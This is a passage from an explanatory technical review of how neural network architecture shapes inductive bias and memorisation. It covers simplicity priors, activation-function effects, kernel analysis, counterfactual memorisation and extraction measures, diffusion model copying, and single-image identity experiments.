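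Even with the larger weights, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions grows roughly as 2^K with complexity K, so the complex functions together still had most of the probability. With the smaller weights, the bias towards simple functions nearly cancelled this growth, and the total probability was about the same at each level of complexity.

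Mingard and colleagues say that the architecture determines the prior, but they changed the prior by changing the initial weights, which are part of the training recipe. Attributing the prior to the architecture is safer for ReLU networks, where they found that the size of these weights hardly affects the prior. They also distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from the question of why one network generalises better than another. Their experiment addresses the first question, but a causal account of architecture has to answer the second.

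### How components shift the preferred complexity

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, used random weights to compare components. They built MLPs with two inputs, drew the weights from a uniform distribution and evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid, which turns its function into a small greyscale image. A Fourier transform then splits the image into waves of different frequencies. Their main measure of complexity is the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

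C = Σ |f̃(k)| ‖k‖ / Σ |f̃(k)|

Here f̃(k) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k. A function made up of a wave of size 0.8 at frequency 1 and one of size 0.2 at frequency 10 has a complexity of 2.8. A single wave at frequency 2.8 has the same complexity, although the two functions are very different. Two other measures, based on polynomials and compression, gave closely correlated results.

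| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activation functions | Low complexity |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine activation | Higher, especially with large weights or many layers |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower, at any depth |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values for each example | Removes the effect of weight size |
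| Gating, which multiplies internal values together | Higher |
| Width | None |

Some of these factors interact. For example, extra layers sharply increase complexity with tanh but hardly change it with ReLU. The effect of weight size also depends on the activation function. Multiplying the weights and bias of a ReLU unit by a positive number only multiplies its output by the same number. Doing this to a tanh unit makes its output change more abruptly, and doing it to a sine unit raises its frequency.

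Teney and colleagues then trained networks on sums of integers, with labels that depended on the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the labels alternate more often as the sum grows. ReLU networks fit the training data for all three divisors but generalised only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions generalised for all three after the researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for tasks whose labels alternated more often, as expected if the complexity that the architecture is biased towards has to match the task's.

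This is better evidence for a mechanism than a comparison of random networks, because the researchers changed the preferred complexity and observed a change in generalisation. However, the constant also multiplies the gradient of each weight, so it can affect training, although Teney and colleagues say that it has no side effects on optimisation. Some activation functions failed with every constant, so preferred complexity can't be the whole explanation.

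The pattern also held in at least one test on language models. An untrained GPT-2 generates fairly repetitive text. Replacing its GELU activation with ReLU made the text more repetitive, and replacing it with tanh or sine made the text less repetitive.

A follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), describes an algorithm that designs the activation function. An inner loop trains a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusts the function's shape, defined by about 50 points, to improve accuracy on validation data. For image classification, the learned function was barely better than ReLU, and a search that started from ReLU ended close to GELU. Learned functions helped much more when the network had to predict a digit's value as a number. They also closed the gap between MLPs and decision trees on 16 tabular datasets, and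 made networks generalise about ten times faster on one remainder task.

The improved networks usually computed more complex functions, which supports the idea that a preference for simplicity can be harmful. But the search optimised accuracy directly, so it could also have changed other properties that affect accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, networks with learned activations and ReLU networks had different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

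### Calculating the bias of a very wide network

Researchers can calculate the inductive bias of some networks. In a very wide network, each weight needs to change only slightly to fit the data, so the output depends almost linearly on the changes. The kernel k(x, x′) describes how much a training step on input x′ changes the output for x. It is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′, and it depends on the architecture and the initial weights.

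Let r be the list of errors on the training examples and K the matrix of kernel values for every pair of examples. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a squared-error loss, the errors follow

dr/dt = −ηKr

where η is the learning rate. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors, or mode, that shrinks without changing shape. If λₖ is the eigenvalue of mode k, the error in that mode is

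rₖ(t) = rₖ(0) exp(−ηλₖt)

At ηt = 3, a mode with an eigenvalue of 1.0 has e⁻³, or 5%, of its error left. A mode with an eigenvalue of 0.1 has e⁻⁰·³, or 74%, left, and does not reach 5% until ηt = 30. An architecture that swapped these two eigenvalues would learn the modes in the opposite order from the same data.

Dorrell, Yuffa and Latham (2023), in *Meta-Learning the Inductive Bias of Simple Neural Circuits*, draw on earlier theory showing that a network needs fewer training examples to learn functions with high eigenvalues. For a ReLU network that trains only its last layer on points from a sphere, the eigenfunctions are smooth waves over the surface, and their eigenvalues fall as their frequency rises. The calculation therefore gives a preference for low frequencies, as random sampling does for ReLU networks.

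The approximation fails when a network learns its features, meaning that training substantially changes what the hidden layers respond to. For example, the network f(x) = awx has two weights, a and w, and its kernel is (a² + w²)xx′. If both weights start at 0.1 and the target is f(x) = x, training brings both weights to 1, and the factor a² + w² rises from 0.02 to 2. Learning becomes a hundred times faster, and one could not predict this from the initial eigenvalue. In a larger network the eigenvectors can change as well, so the network may quickly learn patterns that had low eigenvalues at the start.

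A researcher can check whether the kernel changes during training by calculating it before and after. If it has changed a lot, the initial eigenvalues are a poor guide to what the network learned. This limits the method's use for studying architecture, because a component may have its effect by changing which features the network learns.

### Searching for functions that a network generalises well

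Dorrell and colleagues reverse the usual procedure by searching for functions that a given network generalises well on. They measure the bias of one network, the learner, using functions produced by a second network, the meta-learner. In each round, the meta-learner labels a set of inputs, and the learner trains from new initial weights on about 30 of these inputs. The researchers then measure the learner's error on the remaining inputs and update the meta-learner by gradient descent to reduce this error.

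The easiest function to generalise gives every input the same label. To exclude it, the method penalises functions whose labels are not spread evenly between −1 and 1. It can then find further functions by penalising overlap with those already found. In a test on a learner with a known kernel, 99% of the function the method found lay within the lowest-frequency waves that the theory predicts.

To isolate one design choice, Dorrell and colleagues take two learners that differ only in that choice and train both on the same labels. The meta-learner then minimises the first learner's error minus the second's. In a test, it found a non-linear function on which kernel regression had roughly a tenth of the error of ordinary linear regression. The method would be ideal for comparing components, but two networks that differ in a single component are often similar, and the researchers warn that the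 search is hard to make robust in that case.

They instead ran the one-learner search separately on several versions of a model of the part of a fly's brain that learns which smells are good or bad. Each version had five inputs and 150 hidden units, and each hidden unit was connected to two inputs. When the connections were random, the easiest function to generalise depended on a single input. When one input had many more connections than the others, the function depended on that input.

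They then divided the inputs into two groups and usually connected each hidden unit to two inputs from the same group, as anatomical data from real flies suggest. The network treated the inputs in a group alike only when they also required the weights from the inputs to be positive, so that two inputs to the same hidden unit could not have opposite effects. This looks like an interaction between the pattern of connections and the sign of the weights. However, they report no network with random connections and positive weights, so the effect of positive weights alone is unknown.

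The search can find differences that nobody thought to test for, but its result depends on the distribution of inputs, and a function of thousands of pixels may be impossible to interpret. Maximising the difference between two learners also finds an extreme case, which may have little to do with the tasks that people train networks on.

### Probing models that have already been trained

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures the inductive bias of foundation models, which developers train on a large body of data and then adapt to new tasks. Its probe tests whether a model generalises according to a particular description of the world. In one example, the model's input is a sequence of moves left or right along a line with five positions. The state is the current position, and many different sequences lead to the same position.

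Vafa and colleagues assign a 0 or 1 to each state at random, train the model further on a small set of sequences with these labels, and record its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with many random assignments. If the model generalises by state, two sequences that end in the same state should get the same prediction each time, and sequences that end in different states should often get different ones. They score the two properties separately because a model that always predicts 0 would have the first but not the second. On both scales, a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative model scores 0.

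They applied the probe to five architectures, including Mamba and Mamba-2, two recent relatives of recurrent networks. Each architecture started either from random weights or from weights trained to predict the next move. The scores for giving the same prediction in the same state were:

| Architecture | Line, random weights | Line, pretrained | Othello, random weights | Othello, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
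| Recurrent network | 0.346 | 0.574 | 0.228 | 0.632 |
| LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.438 | 0.563 |
| Transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Mamba | 0.260 | 0.571 | 0.303 | 0.682 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 | 0.617 | 0.468 | 0.653 |

In the board game Othello, where the state is the position of all the pieces, pretraining reduced the range of scores across architectures from 0.48 to 0.14. On the line, it increased the range from 0.21 to 0.30. Pretraining hardly changed the transformer's Othello score in the table, but its score for distinguishing different boards fell from 0.843 to 0.624. After pretraining, the transformer's most likely next move was still legal about 90% of the time.

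In further tests, the models were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, which suggests that they had learned to group boards by their legal moves instead. This would be a useful bias for predicting the next move but a poor one for other tasks, such as deciding which player has more pieces.

Vafa and colleagues found the same problem in a transformer with 109 million weights that they trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly. But when they trained it further to predict the force of gravity, its predictions followed a different, meaningless formula in each of five samples of solar systems. A comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

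Pretrained weights carry information from earlier data, as do the meta-learned weights in Bencomo and colleagues' experiments, so the scores from random weights are more relevant to a study of architecture. A low score rules out only the description being tested, and it could partly reflect how the researchers trained the model on the new labels.

### When training changes the bias

Measurements on networks with random weights can miss biases that training adds. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, found that weight decay strengthens the preference for simple functions in a small network with discrete weights. Sampling untrained networks could not reveal this effect, because weight decay acts only during training. Mingard also reports that training a wide network approximates selection by the prior, and examines how this approximation fails when networks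 learn features.

*Neural Redshift* shows how training can change the complexity a network is biased towards. Teney and colleagues trained MLPs to reproduce a photograph from 40% of its pixels, then shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserves their sizes but destroys their arrangement. ReLU networks went back to computing simple functions, so the complexity they had learned came from the arrangement of their weights. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations still computed more complex functions than before training, because training had changed the sizes of their weights, and random networks with weights of those sizes compute more complex functions.

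They also found that the size of the initial weights affected the pictures that trained ReLU networks produced, although it had no effect on the complexity of random ReLU networks. They suspect that large initial weights make a complex solution harder to reach.

Across architectures, the complexity of a network's function before training is correlated with its complexity after training, but the first need not cause the second. Teney and colleagues argue that the architecture causes both. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a ReLU network on high-frequency waves, so that it began the main training with a complex function, and then trained it on low-frequency waves. The high frequencies eventually disappeared. If this holds more widely, architecture does not affect the solution through the complexity of the starting function, even though that complexity helps to predict the solution.

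The most direct test compares two sets of networks that fit the same training data, one found by sampling random weights and the other by training. Suppose 90% of the sampled networks compute function A and 10% compute function B, while 60 of 100 trained networks compute A and 40 compute B. The standard error of the 60% figure is about 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 30-point gap, and the training process must itself make B more likely.

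Valle Pérez and colleagues made a comparison of this kind on the seven-input network, using a Gaussian process in place of direct sampling. The probabilities of individual functions agreed closely for two variants of SGD, with some scatter. They left out ordinary SGD because it did not reach zero training error. Even when probabilities agree closely over many orders of magnitude, individual ones can be wrong by a factor of two or three, which could be as large as the difference between two architectures. Repeating the test for both architectures with more than one optimiser would show whether the gap between sampling and training depends on the component under study.

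## Measuring the memorisation of individual examples

To measure how far a network has memorised a training example, a researcher has to estimate how well the network would have done on that example without training on it. The main measures of memorisation differ mostly in how they estimate this, and they can rank the same architectures in different orders.

### Training with and without an example

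The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proposed the definition behind most work on counterfactual memorisation. For a training algorithm A, a data set S and an example i with input xᵢ and label yᵢ,

mem(A, S, i) = P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S] − P[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ | h trained on S without i]

Here h is the trained network, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. The algorithm A includes the architecture and the training recipe, so the score measures their combined effect.

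Suppose researchers train 1,000 networks of one architecture on random parts of a data set. A photograph x is in the training data of 700 networks, and 665 of these classify it correctly (0.95). Of the 300 networks that did not train on x, 60 classify it correctly (0.20). The memorisation score is the difference, 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.02. A second architecture classifies x correctly with probability 0.95 after training on it and 0.60 otherwise, so its score is 0.35. Both architectures fit x equally well after training on it, but only the first depends heavily on having done so.

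The second architecture could not have scored above 0.40, because it gets x right 60% of the time without training on it. Average scores are limited in the same way. Averaged over all examples, the first probability is the training accuracy and the second is the accuracy on held-out examples, so an architecture's average memorisation score is the gap between them. If two architectures fit all their training data, the one with the lower held-out accuracy has the higher average score. The scores of individual examples can give more information than this average.

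### Subsampling and the long tail

Retraining without each example in turn takes far too much computation, around five million training runs for 50,000 examples and a standard deviation of 0.1 in each estimate. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each example is then missing from about 30% of the training sets, so the same networks can be used to estimate memorisation for every example. They trained 4,000 networks on each of MNIST and CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet. Their error bound implies a standard deviation of at most about 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.05 with 2,000.

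On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training data lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equal number of random images. Images with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman explains this by the long tail of natural data, in which many examples belong to rare types that appear only once or a few times in the training set. If only one training photograph shows a bee from below, a network that does not learn it will probably fail on similar test photographs. But the network cannot tell from the other training images whether a photograph is rare and correctly labelled or simply mislabelled, so it has to memorise both kinds to be accurate on rare types.

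If this account is right, some memorised training images will each improve accuracy on a particular test image. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised the probability of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 pairs on ImageNet, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and only 35 on MNIST, where the digits vary little. Of the 1,462 ImageNet test images in these pairs, 1,298 appeared in only one pair. Removing the paired training images from CIFAR-100 lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, and the paired test images accounted for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost.

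These results support the long-tail account, with two qualifications. First, most pairs with an influence above 0.4 are near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflects how people collected the data, although over 80% of the pairs are below 0.4. Second, the pairs cover only 2.9% of the ImageNet test images, whereas hundreds of thousands of training images have high memorisation scores. Most of the memorisation therefore doesn't visibly help with any single test image, perhaps because the test set is too small to contain a match.

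As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also trained one ResNet-50 on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on each subset. They found 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They conclude that most memorisation happens before the last layer. The earlier layers had trained on every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training did not remove that image's influence.

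### Whether architectures memorise the same examples

Feldman and Zhang compared architectures by measuring the overlap between the sets of examples that each architecture memorises. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one. If two architectures each memorise 100 examples and share 80, their Jaccard similarity is 80/120, or 0.67.

An overlap below 1 can come from chance, so a comparison between architectures needs a baseline. Two sets of 2,000 ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 produced lists of 1,095 and 1,062 high-influence pairs. About 82% of the pairs in each list were also in the other, a Jaccard similarity of roughly 0.7. The same overlap between two different architectures would therefore not be evidence of a difference. For memorised examples, the baseline overlap was much closer to 1.

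Feldman and Zhang compared ResNet-50 with three other convolutional networks: the shallower ResNet-18, Inception, and DenseNet, which connects each layer to many later ones. They plotted the overlap at every threshold but gave no single summary figure, and found high similarity for both memorised examples and high-influence pairs. Scores differed more between architectures whose accuracies differed more, as expected from the definition. They suggest that memorisation may not be very sensitive to architecture among networks of similar accuracy. This is plausible for these four networks, but all of them have local filters and shared weights, so the result may not extend to MLPs or transformers.

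*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a very different result for language models. Three families of transformers, Pythia, OLMo-2 and Qwen-3, all tended to memorise text that is easy to compress, but no two families memorised any of the same examples. Models within the OLMo-2 family did share memorised examples, as did models within the Qwen-3 family. The study attributes the difference between families to model-specific inductive biases. However, the families also differ in their earlier training data, training recipes and how they split text into pieces, so architecture is only one of several possible causes.

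A comparison can also mislead if each architecture is tested on different examples. *Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) reports average memorisation scores of 0.012 for a CNN and 0.0013 for an MLP on MNIST, and 0.028 and 0.0093 on Fashion-MNIST. It selected the examples by a score that depends on the architecture, and averaged only over those with positive memorisation. The CNN's averages may be higher because it memorised more, or because the procedure gave it examples that are easier to memorise.

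### Counterfactual memorisation of text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the subsampling method to text. They measured the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that a model predicts correctly, instead of the probability of a correct label. For each of three data sets, they trained 400 transformers with about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents.

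The highest-scoring documents were unusual ones, such as text in capital letters, tables and mixtures of languages. The hardest documents had low scores, because even the models that trained on them predicted them badly. A low score can therefore mean either that a model could predict a document well without memorising it or that it failed to memorise it.

Repeated text also gets a low score. Suppose a passage appears in five documents and each model trains on a quarter of the data. A model that did not train on one copy still has a 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% chance of having trained on at least one of the other four, so leaving out one copy makes little difference. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the memorisation score and the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Measures based on what a model generates tend to be higher for repeated text, because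 models reproduce it more often.

### Estimating memorisation from one training run

Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large language model to measure memorisation. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use saved copies of a single model from different points in its training, called checkpoints. Their measure of performance is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text. They borrow a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

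memorisation = (change on the trained batch) − (change on held-out text)

Both changes are measured from just before the model trains on the batch to the checkpoint of interest. Suppose the average log-likelihood of a batch rises from −120 to −90, while that of held-out text rises from −110 to −95. The batch has improved by 30 and the held-out text by 15, so the estimated memorisation is 15. Comparing only the final values would give 5, because the batch was harder to begin with.

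The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, its log-likelihood would have changed as much as that of the held-out text. If the batch contained a lot of computer code and the model was just then learning to program, the batch's log-likelihood might have risen by 25 anyway, and the true effect would be 5. Randomly shuffling the training data makes such a difference between batches unlikely on average. The method also assumes that training on a batch has no effect before it happens.

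Lesci and colleagues applied this to eight Pythia models, transformers with 70 million to 12 billion weights that trained on the same text in the same order. They followed about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones through 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Batches had the strongest immediate effect early in training, when the learning rate was high, but the models later forgot much of this text. At the end of the first pass through the data, they had memorised the most recent batches best. The memorisation pattern in the 410-million-weight model predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-weight one.

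Lesci and colleagues propose that large steps early in training overwrite what the model has stored, and that smaller steps later preserve it. This is reasonable, but the learning rate and the position in the training order changed together in every model, so their effects can't be separated using these data. Biderman and colleagues had earlier studied the same models and found no effect of position on memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the two studies used different measures and statistical methods.

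### An architecture or one trained model

Lesci and colleagues distinguish memorisation by an architecture from memorisation by a particular trained model. Feldman and Zhang's method averages over many networks with different initial weights and training orders, so it estimates memorisation by the architecture. Difference-in-differences estimates memorisation by a particular model, but only for batches, not single examples.

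Suppose 100 models with the same architecture are trained on data containing a telephone number, and 30 of them reproduce it. The average is 0.3, although each model either reproduces the number or does not. A causal claim about architecture concerns this average, but someone whose number is in the training data of a released model needs to know whether that particular model reproduces it.

The Pythia study has only one training run for each size, but the steady trend over eight sizes makes it unlikely that the effect of size is due to chance. Larger Pythia models also differ from smaller ones in both depth and width, so the trend does not show which of the two matters.

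### Extraction and predictable text

Extraction needs only a trained model. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) describes two versions. In discoverable memorisation, the model is given the beginning of a training text and reproduces the rest exactly when it chooses the most probable token at each step. Extractable memorisation, in the narrower sense, requires only that at least one prompt, of any kind, makes the model produce the text.

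Lesci and colleagues point out that treating extraction as memorisation assumes that the model could not have produced the text without training on it. This sets the second probability in Feldman's definition to zero. The assumption is safe for a long and unusual passage but not for a short or predictable one.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often apparently memorised text is just predictable. They gave OLMo 2, a language model with 32 billion weights and public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens. It did so for about 7.5% of the passages in its training data. The rate for comparable passages outside its training data was about 24% as high, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were just predictable text.

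Searching for the right prompt can make a model produce text it never saw in training. Earlier work searched for short prompts that lead a model to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and treated success as evidence of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues reproduced this with Llama 2, then did the same with a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

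They replace the assumption of zero with a comparison. The researcher scores N texts from outside the training data that match the candidate text in source, format and length, and calculates

p = (1 + number of matched texts that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If the candidate scores higher than all 99 matched texts, p is 0.01. Unlike Feldman's method, which compares the same text across different models, this one compares different texts in the same model, so it depends on how well the texts match.

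For a single book, Cooper and colleagues use a different comparison, which sets the threshold for claiming memorisation from a matched book outside the training data. With the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, the threshold was a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ for a passage of 50 tokens. That is an average probability of about 0.29 for each correct token, which is high for unpredictable prose, but nobody could sample enough text for such a passage to appear. They therefore call text extractable only if it passes the comparison and the model is almost certain to produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

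A comparison of architectures needs the same control, because an architecture that models language better also predicts more text it never trained on, and this alone can raise its extraction rate.

Canaries avoid much of this problem, because the researcher invents them at random. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced exposure, which measures how highly the model ranks the inserted canary, by probability, among all those the researcher could have inserted. If there are a million possible canaries and the model gives the inserted one the highest probability, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. The paper also compared architectures with about 620,000 weights each. All of them memorised the canary, but the convolutional ones did so less. They also modelled the rest of the text less well, so they may have memorised less because they had learned less overall.

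### Membership tests

A membership test tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, usually by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) notes that successful extraction implies membership, but extraction can fail on examples that were in the training data. The loss on a text can fall noticeably before the model can reproduce it.

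Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found extreme cases of this in small transformers. Some models had an extraction rate of zero but a membership score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone using only extraction would have concluded that these models had memorised nothing.

Morris and colleagues also predict membership scores from the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its data set. By their formula, a simple loss test should do no better than guessing on an average example when applied to a modern language model, because the model's training set is so large. They checked six predictions on models with about 125 million and 1.5 billion weights. They describe the formula as generally accurate to within 1.5 points, but three of the six predictions were off by about 3, 4 and 9 points. The test was always less successful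 with larger data sets, as predicted.

*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) reports that membership and extraction tests can give conflicting results for the same model, and that models certified as having "unlearned" a text can produce it again after light training on loosely related public data. Failing to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer stores it.

### Memorisation in bits

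Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by how much a trained model helps to compress an example. A text that a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode. If a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language, gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the trained model gives it 2⁻⁴⁰, the trained model has memorised 60 bits of it. Comparing the two models avoids counting predictable text as memorised, but the result depends on the choice of reference.

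One study measured total capacity by training small transformers based on GPT-2 on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits. As the data set grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 per weight. A network with 6.86 million weights memorised 25.1 million bits, the equivalent of about 35,700 sequences. These figures are lower limits on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best way to store the data. Estimates based on factual knowledge are lower, at about 2 bits per weight.

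The models trained on real text memorised it until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorised less of each example and began to generalise better. On the largest data sets, which contained no duplicates, the extraction rate for training text fell to almost exactly the rate for test text, so generalisation could explain all the remaining extractions.

### Two measures, two rankings

Suppose architecture A reproduces a passage after 90% of the training runs that include it and 60% of those that don't, while for architecture B the rates are 70% and 5%. A memorises more as measured by extraction (0.90 against 0.70), but B has the higher counterfactual score, which is the difference between its two rates (0.65 against 0.30). A researcher who reports only one of these measures could draw the wrong conclusion about privacy or inductive bias, because extraction measures what a model will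 reproduce, and the counterfactual score measures how much that depends on one example.

The capacity results from Morris and colleagues contain real reversals of this kind. These figures are for networks trained at 32-bit precision:

| Layers and width | Weights | Total capacity (bits) | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, width 32 | 80,400 | 339,000 | 4.23 |
| 8 layers, width 32 | 169,000 | 512,000 | 3.02 |
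| 4 layers, width 128 | 1,060,000 | 4,020,000 | 3.78 |
| 1 layer, width 256 | 1,330,000 | 4,150,000 | 3.12 |

At width 32, the eight-layer network stores more in total than the one-layer network but less per weight. The two larger networks have nearly the same total capacity, but the one-layer network has a quarter more weights. Which network memorises more depends on whether we compare total capacity or capacity per weight.

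The number of bits stored per weight averages 3.6 but varies between designs, and depth does not have a consistent effect. At width 256, the eight-layer network stores more per weight than the one-layer network (3.96 bits against 3.12), whereas at width 32 the one-layer network stores more. Depth and width appear to interact, unless the narrow eight-layer network was harder to train.

### Which images diffusion models copy

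Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The findings of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on which training images these models copy first.

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found that diffusion models copy isolated images most. They argue that copying depends on how many training images lie near a given one. If a region around an image has probability p, a training set of P images will have about P × p images in it. With 10,000 images, a probability of 1/1,000 gives ten neighbours, which a model can combine in new ways. A probability of 1/100,000 gives an average of 0.1, so the image will usually have no neighbours.

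They trained models on parts of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and measured how isolated each training image was by its distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The models copied isolated images more often, though this relationship weakened as the training set grew. The models also copied images from varied classes more often than images from uniform ones. For example, they copied trucks and cars more than aeroplanes and ships, which often share a blue background.

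The measure used may exaggerate this effect. It counts a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than about a third of its distance to the second nearest. An imperfect copy at a distance of 1 would count if the second-nearest image were at a distance of 5, but not if it were at a distance of 2, so imperfect copies of isolated images are more likely to be counted. The same calculation on held-out photographs showed almost no relationship with isolation. This is reassuring, but the check is only partial because held-out photographs are not imperfect copies.

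Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 different strings from an artificial grammar in which some rules are more common than others. For each training string, they recorded when in training it first appeared among 100,000 generated samples. Strings made with common rules appeared earlier. Models trained on 10,000 CelebA portraits also reproduced images with common combinations of attributes before those with rare ones.

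The grammar allows about 6.4 billion strings, so an average training string has only about a 0.00002 chance of appearing in 100,000 samples by luck, which means the models were copying. But how soon a training example first appears also depends on how often the model generates that type of output. Suppose 1,000 generated images resemble a common training image and 1% of them are copies, while 20 resemble an isolated image and 40% are copies. The model produces ten copies of the common image and eight of the isolated one, so the common image will probably appear first, even though outputs resembling the isolated image are forty times as likely to be copies.

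The two findings could therefore both be true, and neither contradicts the long-tail account. Feldman and Zhang measured how much a classifier's answer for an image depends on having trained on that image. Common images score low because the classifier gets them right even without training on them, regardless of the order in which it learns images. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues do cast doubt on the idea that generative models copy outliers first, but the long-tail account does not imply this. Neither study of diffusion models included retraining without particular images. Retraining this way and recording both the copying rate and the time of the first copy would show whether any conflict remains.

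Merger and Goldt measured isolation by the pixel distance between images, but they acknowledge that a network may compare images through a learned representation that depends on its architecture. A network that treats shifted versions of an image as alike would in effect give each image more neighbours. Architecture could then change which examples a model memorises, even with the same training data.

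## Changing one component at a time in networks trained on a single image

A network trained on thousands of images usually learns general patterns and also memorises some examples, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a change in its design. In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang and colleagues simplified the problem by training each network on a single image. They varied depth, filter size and other components one at a time, and examined which function each network learned.

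### The task

The network had to reproduce its one training image, a 28×28-pixel handwritten 7 from MNIST. Zhang and colleagues count the network as generalising if it copies any input (the identity function), and as memorising if it produces the 7 for every input (a constant function).

This fits the definition of counterfactual memorisation. Suppose a researcher retrains the network on a 3 instead of the 7. A network that learns the identity function still reproduces a 7 when given one, so its memorisation score for the 7 is zero. A network that learns a constant function outputs a 3 when given a 7, so it reproduced the 7 before only because it had trained on it. Zhang and colleagues retrained convolutional networks on a 3 and on a 0, and depth had the same effect.

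Training used SGD for two million steps without weight decay. By default, the fully connected networks had 2,048 units in each hidden layer, and the convolutional networks had 5×5 filters and 128 channels, which are parallel maps of the image, each computed with its own filters. Every design could represent the identity function. Even with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, a network can keep the positive and negative parts of each pixel in two channels and subtract one from the other at the end. So if a network fits the training image, a 7, but fails to copy other images, training reached a different function even though the network could represent the identity.

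The test images included other digits, clothing, simple patterns and random images with a chosen correlation with the 7. The researchers measured how strongly each output correlated with the input and with the 7. Test images that look like the 7 are of little use for telling the two functions apart, because both give nearly the same output for them.

### What one fully connected layer learns

The simplest network multiplies the input by a matrix W, which starts at random values W⁰. For the training image x̂, the loss is ½‖Wx̂ − x̂‖², and its gradient is

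(W − I)x̂x̂ᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Each step of gradient descent therefore adds a matrix of the form ux̂ᵀ, which changes the network's response only to the part of an input that lies along x̂. The final matrix is W⁰ + ûx̂ᵀ. It has to turn x̂ into x̂, so û = (I − W⁰)x̂/‖x̂‖². For a new input x, the output is

f(x) = x∥ + W⁰x⊥

where x∥ is the part of x along the training image and x⊥ is the part at right angles to it.

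In two dimensions, let the training input be (1, 0) and let W⁰ have rows (0.3, −0.5) and (0.2, 0.4). Then û = (0.7, −0.2), and the trained matrix has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0.4). Training has corrected the first column and left the second unchanged. The input (0, 1) therefore gives (−0.5, 0.4), the second column of W⁰, so the network hasn't learned the identity. The input (2, 0) gives (2, 0), so it hasn't learned a constant function either.

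A random image of 784 pixels has almost nothing in common with the 7, so the single-layer network's output for it is almost pure noise, as Zhang and colleagues observed. ReLU networks with one hidden layer behaved much like the single-layer network, but those with three began to output the 7, and one with nine output it clearly for every test image. Deep networks without activation functions also moved towards the constant function, although they needed more layers.

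Depth mattered more than the number of weights. A linear network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units has 3.2 million weights, and one with three hidden layers of 784 units has 2.5 million. The deeper network behaved less like a single layer, even though it had fewer weights.

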